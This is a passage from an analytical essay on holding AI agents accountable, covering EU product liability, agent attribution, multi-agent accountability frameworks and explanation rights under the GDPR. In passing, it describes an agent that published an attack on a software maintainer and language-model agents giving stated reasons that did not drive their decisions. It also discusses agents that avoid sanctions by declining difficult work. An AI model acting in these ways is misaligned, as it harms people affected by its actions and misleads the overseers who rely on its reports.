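- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for opaque agents. According to the directive's preamble, claimants can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. Opacity therefore puts the manufacturer at a disadvantage. This gives it a reason to keep good traces and make its systems easier to explain.

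The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it does not cover purely financial losses. Moffatt, Matthias's stranded executive and the claimant whom the benefits office wrongly refused therefore could not have used it. The same article reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent.

Product liability also applies more readily to manufacturers than to users. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's product can count as one too. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the law also covers importers and, under some conditions, online platforms, which helps claimants when the manufacturer is outside the EU. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a tax adviser who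 drafts letters with ChatGPT is probably not a manufacturer. The adviser's clients would have to rely on the ordinary rules for professional mistakes.

The responsibility gap can return through the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge when the product went on sale. Germany, the Netherlands and at least seven other states are keeping the defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough, but researchers still understand little about why large models fail, so AI companies will surely try this defence.

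National laws are far from complete. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Until a state passes its law, its courts must keep applying the old one, though they should read it in line with the directive where they can. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December, so there are no judgments yet on how the presumptions work for AI.

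A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of the gap for users. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who claim that somebody's fault in providing or using AI harmed them. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules, and the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules. The AI Act is a weak substitute for the directive because it regulates companies and lets authorities fine them but does not give victims a right to compensation.

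### The nearest human

The hardest objection to this view is that the wrong person may be made to answer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

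Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators still received much of the blame. The clerk in the benefits office is in a similar position, since he reviewed a refusal he could not have stopped alone. A company might keep a human reviewer partly because the reviewer can take the blame.

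Defenders of the view can reply that it requires the people with control to answer, and that blaming the clerk misapplies it. Strict liability helps because a claimant can claim directly against the manufacturer without proving anything about the operator. Under the EU directive, an operator's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim. Employers also generally pay for what their employees do wrong at work, and in *Moffatt* nobody looked for an employee to blame.

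These replies work well for compensation but less well for workplace discipline and criminal law, where the aim is to find an individual at fault. Arizona prosecutors, for example, charged the safety driver in the Uber crash but not the company. California's law also lets a developer argue that whoever was using its AI was at fault. Whoever demands the account can avoid blaming an operator unfairly by checking whether the operator had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. If any was missing, whoever designed the job that way should answer for the failure.

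### Agents that deal with other firms' agents

So far, each agent has had one company or a chain of companies behind it. It is less clear whose act is whose when agents from different firms make deals with each other. Blycha and colleagues call the problem the "legal attribution gap". For every act of an agent, they argue, the law must be able to establish:

1. for which legal person the agent acts;
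2. whether that person had the authority to do this and passed it on to the agent;
3. whether the person had the legal capacity to act;
4. which rights and obligations follow;
5. whether and how anyone can enforce them;
6. who is liable for any loss, and for how much.

In one example, a company's treasury agent sends a payment instruction to its bank's payment agent, which carries it out. Digital credentials show that each agent may connect to the other's systems, but not what the company authorised its agent to spend, because those limits are in documents that neither agent can read during the transaction.

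The companies behind these agents are easy to identify because they have a contract with each other. It is harder to decide whether an agent had the authority to act. Suppose the company limited its agent to payments of up to €50,000 and the agent orders one of €400,000. If the agent were a human employee, the bank could usually enforce the deal as long as the company had led it to believe that the employee had authority. Giving an agent working credentials might count as doing so, but courts have not settled this. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, told investors in November 2026 that it is unclear when an agent's actions create binding obligations for its user. Some banks have started to block outside agents from customers' accounts.

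In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority considered what the firm's programmer knew when he wrote the program. This approach makes sense for a program that only follows its author's rules, but it is strained for a language-model agent that negotiates a deal its developer did not foresee.

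A model law that the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties agree otherwise, so there is no need to look for a mind behind the action. But the other side cannot rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. This is a sensible starting point, but states must adopt it, and applying it requires records that show what each side could have expected. Blycha and colleagues go much further, proposing a public registry that ties every agent to a legal person, with software that checks each act against the agent's legal authority before it happens. They are promoting their own design and are still testing it in simulations. A registry would help most when an agent's operator is unknown, as in the OpenClaw case, but operators who want to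 hide are the least likely to register.

An alternative is to make the agent itself a legal person, with assets that a court could award to victims. Companies are already legal persons without a body or a conscience, and the agent's assets could compensate victims when nobody can trace the operator. But a company acts through people whom a court can fine, disqualify or imprison, whereas an agent's owner could give it very little money and let it take the blame. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, whom the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, warns that personhood could let those who profit from AI avoid liability for the harm it does. Compulsory insurance could provide the same money while leaving the owner liable, so personhood would help mainly when an agent has no identifiable owner. Even then, someone would have to set the money aside beforehand, and the law could make them the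 responsible party instead.

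## The view that agents should be built to give and demand accounts

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several people or programs interact, want to build agents that report what they did, answer questions about it and demand the same of other agents. An agent can do this without being a legal person or deserving any blame. Making an agent a legal person would give its victims someone to sue, but it would not help anyone find out what went wrong. Cranefield and Oren point out that most research treats AI as an object of accountability, and they ask what an agent would need to take part in accountability.

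The main purpose of giving and demanding accounts is improvement. Cranefield and Oren think accountability can help groups of agents learn, as it does in human organisations. An agent that expects questions about a task has a reason to put effort into it. If it fails, its account can show that the cause was outside its control. The account-taker can then send it a better plan, which other agents can adopt too.

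Chopra and Singh's *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (2018) gives an example of how this can work when nobody is to blame. A finance company's mortgage algorithm uses no information about race but turns out to reject creditworthy black applicants. A regulator calls the company to account and clears it, because it broke no lending rule, was not careless and could not have known. The company was still accountable, since it had to answer to the regulator. The regulator can now close the gap in the rules and make lenders report their outcomes every quarter.

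### Writing down who answers to whom

Chopra and Singh, in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that many problems in organisations arise because it is unclear who answers to whom. They propose writing a list of accountability requirements, each of which names an account-giver, an account-taker, a condition, and what the account-taker may expect when the condition holds. Both parties must be people or organisations, never software. An expectation becomes a requirement once the organisation recognises it as legitimate. For example, people at a meeting may vaguely expect the last one out to switch off the lights, but if the group adopts this as a rule, whoever leaves last has to answer for lights left on.

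Chopra and Singh distinguish several kinds of requirement, and the benefits office from the earlier example could use all of them:

| Kind | Who answers | To whom | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Benefits office | Claimant | The office refuses a claim | It sends the legally required reasons within 14 days |
| Claim of fact | Model's supplier | Benefits office | The model scores a claim | The score uses only the data listed in the contract |
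| Authorisation | Benefits office | Claimant | The claimant appeals | The claimant can see the whole file, including the score |
| Prohibition | Model's supplier | Benefits office | The supplier receives claimants' data | It must not use the data for other customers |
| Power | Benefits office | Clerk | The clerk finds an error in a proposed refusal | The clerk can stop the refusal alone |

Each row gives somebody the right to complain. Under the first, the office has to answer for sending a letter that contains no reasons, no matter how the model reached its score. The last row would make the biggest change, because it would let the clerk override the office's two-objection rule. If the office gave the clerk this power and its software ignored the clerk's objection, the office would have to answer to the clerk.

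Chopra and Singh tried their method on a published study of patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. Nurses often failed to report free beds, sometimes because a new patient meant an hour of cumbersome work just before the end of a shift. Patients also waited for hours in the emergency department because the receiving nurse was not ready to hear the handover report. In their redesign, the receiving department commits to reporting free beds immediately and authorises the emergency department to upload its reports. The hospital also gives employees the power to decline work beyond their capacity.

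The hospital did not test this redesign, and Chopra and Singh accept that staff could still break their commitments. The exercise shows that the method can describe a messy workplace and helps a hospital know whom to ask when a bed goes unreported, but it is weaker evidence that staff would report more beds.

### The terms on which an agent joins

Sometimes everyone does their job and the result is still bad. *The AThOS Project*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, describes a building site where one worker prepares a wall and another has agreed a price for painting it white. The first worker fills the holes with dark filler left over from another job, so the painter does not have enough paint to finish at that price. It is hard to say who should answer for this, because the first worker did the assigned task, the painter never asked for a light-coloured surface, and the organisation did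 not check that the two jobs fitted together.

Baldoni and colleagues want agents to settle such terms in advance. They propose five principles, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for establishing who is accountable:

1. All dealings that agents may have to answer for take place within one organisation.
2. An agent can join only by taking on a role that the organisation has defined.
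3. The agent must know which powers come with the role before it accepts.
4. An agent answers only for goals it has explicitly accepted.
5. An agent can state what it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject those terms.

The fourth principle follows from the view that agents should answer for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, could have avoided it and could tell right from wrong. An agent cannot meet the last condition if nobody told it what was expected. A second, practical reason for the principle is that an organisation usually cannot inspect the code of another company's agent, so it has to rely on what the agent says it can do. By accepting a goal, an agent declares that the goal is possible on the terms the agent requested. If the agent asked for too little, or the goal was never possible, the agent has to answer for the failure, because the organisation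 relied on that declaration.

Their ADOPT protocol turns the principles into an exchange of commitments. First, the agent offers to take on a role, the organisation accepts, and the agent commits to using the role's powers when the organisation needs them. The two then negotiate each goal. The organisation commits to assigning the goal and supplying what the agent needs, and the agent commits to achieving the goal if the organisation does both.

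On the building site, the painter would have asked for a white wall, and the organisation would have added that requirement to the first worker's goal. If the worker accepted the goal and then used dark filler, they would have broken an explicit promise. If the organisation never passed on the request, it would have to answer for the dark filler instead.

Model checking, an automated method that examines every possible run of a protocol, can confirm that the organisation never assigns a goal an agent has not accepted, but not that agents will keep their promises. Under the principles, the first agent in a chain of tasks to miss its goal must also answer for every later goal that depended on it. This gives an investigator a place to start, but it is harsh, since a supplier who delivers bricks a day late could have to answer for all the building work that depended on them.

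### Getting an account to someone who can use it

Even a correct explanation may be useless to the agent that receives it. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues illustrate this in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* with a cash machine run by two agents. One deals with the customer, and the other converts the typed amount into a number. When a customer types "one hundred" in words, the converting agent can report only that it found a letter where it expected a digit. It has no information about where the text came from or what it was for. The agent dealing with the customer has that information and can ask the customer to try again. If many customers type amounts in words, it could bring in a component that can interpret such amounts.

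Baldoni and colleagues conclude that AI systems need both better explanations and channels that carry accounts to the right place. Explainable AI mostly aims to make individual decisions understandable, but this may not be enough. The converting agent's decision was already understandable, yet the customer would have got no money if the report had stayed where it was.

In *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio define such a channel with the formula A(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*), which means that agent *x* is accountable to agent *y* for result *u* once condition *r* holds. In the cash machine, *x* is the converting agent, *y* is the agent that deals with the customer, *r* is the arrival of the typed text, and *u* is its conversion into a number. Once the text has arrived, *y* may ask about the conversion, and *x* must report either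 that it succeeded or what prevented it, though *x* is not obliged to succeed.

Agents also declare which results they take responsibility for. Designers can then check that each duty to give an account matches a responsibility the same agent has accepted. Designers also list the events that would make a result impossible, and when one occurs, the system automatically requests an account. The agent that receives the account tries to fix the problem. If it can't, it can pass the account to the agent it answers to, and so on until the account reaches an agent that can.

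Many agent organisations respond to a failure by penalising the agent. MOISE, a well-known framework for building such organisations, gives the agent the same instruction again. Baldoni and colleagues object that a penalty may deter failures but does not repair them, and that repeating an instruction is pointless if the cause of the failure is beyond the agent's control.

Their later work adds accountability agreements. According to Cranefield and Oren, these record who answers to whom about which task, when the account-taker may ask, and what form the account should take. An agent can build its account of a large task from the accounts of agents that did the smaller ones. *Accountability in Multi-Agent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the approach in JaCaMo, a platform for programming groups of agents. Cranefield and Oren think the approach handles the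 information phase well when agents are similar and see the task in the same way. But it assumes a single list of events is enough, so it leaves little room for debate.

### Agents that can be questioned

Debate demands more of an agent. In their earlier paper, Cranefield and colleagues list the properties it would need:

- **Expectation-aware:** it recognises what others expect of it and plans accordingly.
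- **Answerable:** it can answer later questions about its decisions.
- **Argumentative:** it can defend and challenge beliefs, plans and norms in a long exchange.
- **Meta-cognitive:** it can change its own plans, norms or way of choosing as a result.
- **Value-aware:** if its actions affect people, it considers what matters to those it works for.

On this view, answerability is a duty with limits. The two parties must settle which questions the account-taker may ask, how far back the questions may go and how soon the agent must reply. A reply is valid only if the agent's trace supports the answer and the agent gives reasons the answer depends on, meaning that the answer would not follow from the trace without them. Suppose a robot says it took a long route because a bridge was closed. If the trace would lead to the same conclusion without the closure, the closure is not a valid reason. If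 the trace cannot settle the question, the robot may say so.

Cranefield and Oren use a fictional earthquake to show what such questioning could achieve. Several countries send robots and drones, which work under one human operator. A robot carrying supplies gives way to another that is rescuing casualties, takes a different route and meets an obstacle that is not on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the wounded get much worse.

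The operator asks the supply robot why it did not take the direct route, and it replies that the rescue robot was in the way. The rescue robot explains that it was on a high-priority rescue. The operator accepts this and asks the supply robot why it did not request a special mapping flight. It answers that a norm allows such requests only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old.

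Neither robot did anything wrong, so the operator changes the norm to let robots request a flight once their map is an hour old. The operator also sends a large drone with the missing supplies and postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often.

The next day is cold, and a mapping drone falls out of the sky. The operator's supervisor questions both the operator and the drone, and finds that the drone's battery check ignored the temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator gives every drone a better check. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working because they missed maintenance. The supervisor learns that the operator never consulted a technician, and makes doing so compulsory.

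The story is useful because the human operator also has to give an account, and because fixing one failure causes another. It also shows how much accountability depends on the supply robot's design, which lets the robot quote the norm it followed and lets the operator correct the failure by changing one number.

Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda, and several of its problems involve judgment. An account-taker needs a standard of adequate performance. A taxi driver who promised a journey of 20 to 30 minutes and took 25 has not failed, even if the trip could have been done in 20. The account-taker also has to decide whether an inquiry is worth the effort, and how to direct remedies at the agents that need them. In the earthquake, arguably only the drones from warm countries needed a new battery check.

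Cranefield and Oren suggest that large language models could advise on debates, judgments and remedies, because their training data include many examples of people holding each other to account. Researchers would first have to find out how often the models invent things. Cranefield and Oren also propose a simulated rescue mission that gradually gets harder, to test whether accountability keeps a group of agents performing well.

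### A simulation of hoarding

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a different approach, in which software records what each agent sees, does and gains, and looks for harmful patterns such as alliances. It then intervenes by changing agents' rewards, limiting their communication or redistributing resources. In the simulations, agents compete for a shared resource that refills at every step, communicate only with their neighbours and are penalized for hoarding.

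Alqithami compared 16 configurations, varying the number of agents (10 or 50), the penalty (light or heavy), whether there was redistribution, and whether agents could see some system-wide figures. The simulations measured the average reward and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything.

Letting agents see some system-wide figures reduced inequality most consistently, in seven of eight comparisons. Redistribution reduced inequality in all four comparisons with 50 agents, but increased it in three of the four with 10. Inequality was higher under the heavier penalty in six of eight comparisons. Rewards also varied widely. With 50 agents, a heavy penalty and system-wide figures, the average reward was 239.59 with redistribution and 4.28 without it.

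Alqithami reports that hoarding alliances broke up after the framework intervened, but all 16 configurations used the framework, so they do not show how much hoarding it prevented. In the abstract, Alqithami also mentions up to 100 agents and states that interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90 per cent of configurations. The reported results stop at 50 agents and include no count to support the 90 per cent figure.

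This also may not count as accountability, since nobody asks the agents why they hoarded or gives them a chance to justify it. The software detects a pattern and changes the incentives, which is closer to automated policing. That may still be useful when thousands of agents act too quickly for anyone to question them.

### Agents that may break a norm

Questioning matters most when an agent had a good reason to break a rule. Chopra and Singh imagine a nurse who sees that a patient's heart is stopping and gives a controlled drug without the required prescription. The nurse has broken a rule and must explain why, but may deserve praise. Chopra and Singh therefore object to treating accountability as a penalty for violations. If the nurse could pay a fine and say nothing, the hospital would never learn that its rule fails in emergencies.

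*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to machines that disobey their users. A robot guide dog should refuse the command to go if a driver is running a red light. A robot taxi might refuse an illegal U-turn on an empty street, and an assistant might refuse to send phishing emails. In the paper's scheme, the machine checks whether a command is feasible, safe, consistent with its norms and efficient. If it refuses, it must give reasons that the user can challenge.

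The user can sometimes override the refusal, depending on the reason for it:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger people or things around the machine | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would damage the machine or disrupt more important work | In an emergency |
| It would be illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |

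To override an agent's refusal, the user must show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the consequences. If the agent refused because of a norm, the user and the agent must first settle the disagreement through argument.

The last row of the table, which requires the assistant to send phishing emails if the user insists and accepts liability, is hard to defend. Slavkovik and colleagues do not let users override a refusal that protects bystanders, because bystanders have not consented to the risk. The recipients of the phishing emails have not consented either. A better rule would depend on who bears the harm, whether or not it is physical. The user's acceptance of liability would not settle who is liable anyway, since the manufacturer may still be legally liable to the victims.

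Slavkovik and colleagues have sketched such a machine but not yet built it. The most useful part of their proposal for accountability is the record the machine would create. If a user overrode a warning, an account-taker could see who made the decision, what warning the machine had given and what the user knew.

### When the agent is a learned model

Most of these frameworks assume an agent with goals and plans that someone can read. Cranefield and colleagues had in mind programs that store their beliefs and goals explicitly and choose from a library of plans. Language-model agents have no such store or library to inspect.

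Suppose the supply robot in the earthquake ran on a language model. If the operator asked why it had not requested a mapping flight, it might cite the norm about old maps whether or not that norm had affected its decision. The operator could then change a norm that had nothing to do with the delay. Even if the answer was right, rewriting the norm in the robot's instructions would not guarantee that the model followed it next time, so the operator would have to test the change.

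Much of this approach still works when the agent is a black box. Chopra and Singh's requirements bind people and organisations, so nobody has to look inside the agent to apply them. Baldoni and colleagues designed ADOPT for agents whose code the organisation cannot read. An organisation can record which goal an agent accepted, on what terms, and whether it achieved that goal. The agent can also report facts about the world that others can check, for example by sending a drone to see whether a road is blocked.

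But the agent's own promises are worth less. In Baldoni and colleagues' framework, an agent that accepts responsibility for a task declares that it has a plan, and they admit that this declaration proves nothing about what the agent will do. A language model can agree to almost anything without having a plan. An organisation that relies on the agent's agreement should therefore want the deployer to test the agent on similar tasks first and take responsibility for its promise.

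### Sanctions on software

Under Bovens's definition, an account-giver must be able to face consequences. Chopra and Singh note that organisations in computing usually cannot coerce their members, so these organisations typically sanction a member by expelling it or taking the complaint to a wider organisation. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder to avoid sanctions.

A sanction can plausibly change the behaviour of an agent built to maximise a score, if it lowers the score. Alqithami's penalties work this way, although they are a means of control rather than punishment in the ordinary sense. Fining a language-model agent that does not learn between tasks will not improve its later behaviour. Somebody would have to retrain it or change its instructions. Expelling it protects the organisation for a while, but its operator could bring back the same model under another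 name. Expelling the operator would be more effective, because the operator has business to lose.

Agents that do respond to sanctions may become too cautious. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen observed that people who expect to be held to account become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Rational agents can have the same problem, although Cranefield and Oren think they should not, since it seems to come from human psychology. An agent that loses points for failing but not for declining does best by declining anything difficult, and Baldoni's fourth principle lets it do so.

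However, consequences need not be punishments. After an agent gives its account and answers questions, someone can correct it, limit its permissions or take it out of service. This is enough for the learning that Cranefield and Oren want, though it does not close Danaher's retribution gap.

### When the organisation itself fails

In the benefits office, the two-objection rule could let a wrongful refusal through even if the supplier and the clerk kept every promise and the robot followed its script exactly. Chopra and Singh would blame the system's norms, just as they blame society for making Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, choose between stealing bread and letting his sister's family starve. But the claimant would still not know who has to explain the rule or change it.

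The frameworks offer a partial answer. Chopra and Singh treat an organisation as a party that can answer to its members and belong to a wider organisation, which can hear complaints about it. ADOPT makes the organisation answer for its own commitments, and in the earthquake example the operator answers to a supervisor. This chain of accountability has to end with a person or body outside the software that has real power, such as a court or a regulator. When agents from several firms form a temporary group, a court may have no legal person to summon unless the firms name one at the start.

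People outside the organisation are in a weaker position. The agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer did not share an organisation with him under Baldoni's first principle and had never accepted a goal of treating him fairly, so it would have nothing to answer for. An organisation's designers could exploit this by having their agents accept only narrow goals.

Chopra and Singh do better here, because they make the patient a party to the hospital's requirements. They also want designers to consider whether everyone affected has been involved, but their method does not require a company to involve them. The law can impose duties that nobody has accepted. For example, a pedestrian can sue a careless carmaker without having made an agreement with the company or its cars.

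## The view that accountability requires explanation

Some laws require companies and public bodies to explain what their software decided. These laws reflect a widespread view that nobody can account for an agent's decision without being able to explain it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, cite a review of AI ethics guidelines worldwide in which explainability, together with related ideas such as transparency, was the most prominent principle. Scholars often describe explainability as a necessary condition for accountable AI.

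### The argument for explainable AI

The argument behind these calls has five steps:

1. To account for an act, the account-giver must offer reasons that justify it.
2. When an agent decides on an organisation's behalf, those reasons must include whatever led the agent to its decision.
3. If the agent is a black box, its makers and users don't know what that was.
4. They therefore cannot justify the decision, and the person it harmed cannot tell what to contest.
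5. So an accountable organisation must use agents whose decisions it can explain.

The benefits office fits this description because nobody there knows whether the bad score resulted from the claimant's income, the claimant's postcode or a typing error. The claimant therefore doesn't know which of these to dispute.

The weakest claim is that a justification must always include the agent's own reasons. If a claimant's income is above the legal limit, the law justifies refusing the claim, and it hardly matters how the model reached its score. The tribunal in *Moffatt* found Air Canada careless without learning how its chatbot worked.

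The argument is much stronger when the norm concerns the reasons for a decision. A landlord may turn down a tenant because of bad references but not because of race, and the two refusals look the same from outside. The argument is also strong when a decision takes judgment and no rule fixes the right answer. The philosopher Scott Robbins, whom Lima and colleagues discuss, similarly thinks that whether to demand an explanation should depend on the decision, not on the technology that made it.

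### What courts need to know

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) finds that three conditions usually hold when US law requires people to explain a decision: the decision affected someone else, knowing about an error would be useful (for example, because the victim could get compensation), and there is some reason to suspect an error. A surgeon who postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon gives grounds for suspicion, and so does a car that veers off an empty road.

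US law varies widely in when it requires an explanation. Judges must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge it, but nobody can make a jury explain its verdict. Under strict liability, a manufacturer's reasons for a design are irrelevant. US law therefore deliberately holds some people accountable without requiring them to give reasons.

When the law does demand an explanation, it usually wants the answer to at least one of three questions:

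- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a particular factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

A court can learn why a model made a decision without following its calculations, just as it doesn't need to examine a banker's neurons. To find out whether a lender's model used race, an expert can resubmit an application with only the race changed. If the decision changes, that may be enough for the court, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its code. However, the lender needs to have stored the original data.

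This test can miss discrimination. A model can infer race from shopping habits or an address, so changing the entry for race may have no effect even though race influences the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want developers to collect sensitive data solely to check for such substitutes. Another difficulty is that a self-driving car's inputs are pixels, not concepts such as "pedestrian". Developers can train a system to connect the two, but only for concepts they thought of in advance, and a lawsuit may depend on one that nobody anticipated. Courts could then draw conclusions against the party that should have had the information, as they already do when records are missing.

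Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI system should, for now, have to provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human. This is a sensible minimum, because otherwise an official could escape a duty to give reasons by handing the decision to software.

### Tracking and tracing

Another argument for explanation starts from "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes such control as the right kind to avoid responsibility gaps. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

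Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It must do so in a range of circumstances and not just by luck. A model that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies illustrates a failure of tracking. It did well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. An explanation that highlights the snow exposes this mistake, whereas a test on more photos of the same kind would not. A benefits model could be right most of the time for an equally bad reason, such as treating everyone who has recently moved house as a likely fraud.

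Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. We judge drunk drivers in a similar way: they may have had little control at the moment of the crash, but they are responsible for having chosen to drink.

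The same person has to meet both demands. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets both demands, although the two groups together know everything they need to.

Tracing requires less than many advocates of explainable AI ask for. A manager at the benefits office could satisfy the condition by knowing from trials that the model misjudges people who have just moved, and accepting responsibility for using it anyway, even without being able to explain a single score. The claimant would still not know why their claim had failed. The need for control is therefore a reason to understand the system as a whole, but the reason to explain individual cases is that claimants have a right to contest decisions.

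### Four ways to explain a refusal

Suppose the benefits model gives each claim a risk score from 0 to 100 and supports a refusal at 60 or above. The claimant scored 72. There are four main ways to explain this.

The office could use a model simple enough to read. It might add 40 points for an income close to the limit, 20 for a missing document and 12 for a recent move. The clerk could check the sum by hand, and the tribunal could ask who approved the 12 points for moving house. Lima and colleagues favour readable models because such models keep attention on the developers' responsibilities. But a simple model may be less accurate, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that insisting on explanations can mean rejecting a system that makes fewer errors.

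If the model is a black box, the office needs a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the decision. One kind is feature importance, which ranks the inputs by their effect on the score. For example, replacing the claimant's recent move with a typical address history might lower the score from 72 to 50, while replacing the income with a typical one lowers it only to 65. Two common tools refine this idea. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for them. SHAP divides the score among the inputs by averaging how much each one changes it when the inputs are added in different orders.

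A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different result, such as "if your income had been €90 a month lower, your score would have been 59". It shows the claimant which figure to check and reveals little about the model. But several counterfactuals can be true, so the office could mention the income and leave out the more embarrassing fact that a longer stay at the same address would also have changed the result.

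In this office, the counterfactual could also mislead. Under the two-objection rule, a better score would have saved the claim only if the robot or the clerk had also objected. The clerk sees the score and might have objected if it had been better, but no explanation of the model covers how the clerk would have responded, so explaining the score is not enough to explain the refusal.

Finally, an agent built on a language model can give reasons for its own decision, for example that the declared income exceeded the limit. Such explanations are easy to produce, and the agent can answer follow-up questions in ordinary language, but the stated reason may not have influenced the decision.

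Each kind of explanation can answer different questions in the three phases of accountability:

| Explanation | Information | Debate | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Which rules produced the score? | Is each rule defensible? | Did the office adopt an unlawful rule? |
| Feature importance | Which inputs mattered most? | Should a recent move count for so much? | Did the score depend heavily on a forbidden input? |
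| Counterfactual | What would have changed the score? | Is the recorded income correct? | Would correct data have led to a different score? |
| Agent's stated reasons | What reason does the agent give? | How does it respond to objections? | None, until someone checks the reasons |

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest checking a post-hoc explanation by treating it as a simple rule and comparing the rule's predictions with the model's, on the original case and on slight variations of it. A regulator could then require the predictions to agree in a certain share of cases. This works for feature importance and counterfactuals, but it is harder to apply to a prose explanation that makes no clear prediction.

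The tribunal would need people to account for whether the office tested the model before buying it and why a manager chose the two-objection rule, because none of these explanations covers either question.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data) must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

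Article 15 lets people ask the controller whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and expected consequences of the decisions for them. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, so lawyers long disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation.

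The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled that accountability requires explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed, however, showed very good credit. An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain its assessment properly, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, decided that the agency had already done enough.

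An expert for the Viennese court that heard her challenge thought she should receive her own data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles the agency actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

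The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful. The short explanation the Court prefers is easier to understand than the expert's list but harder for the customer to verify, so authorities and courts will have to do much of the checking.

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The agency might therefore be able to withhold its formula from the customer, but it could not refuse to explain anything on grounds of secrecy. The Court also ruled out national laws, such as Austria's, that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

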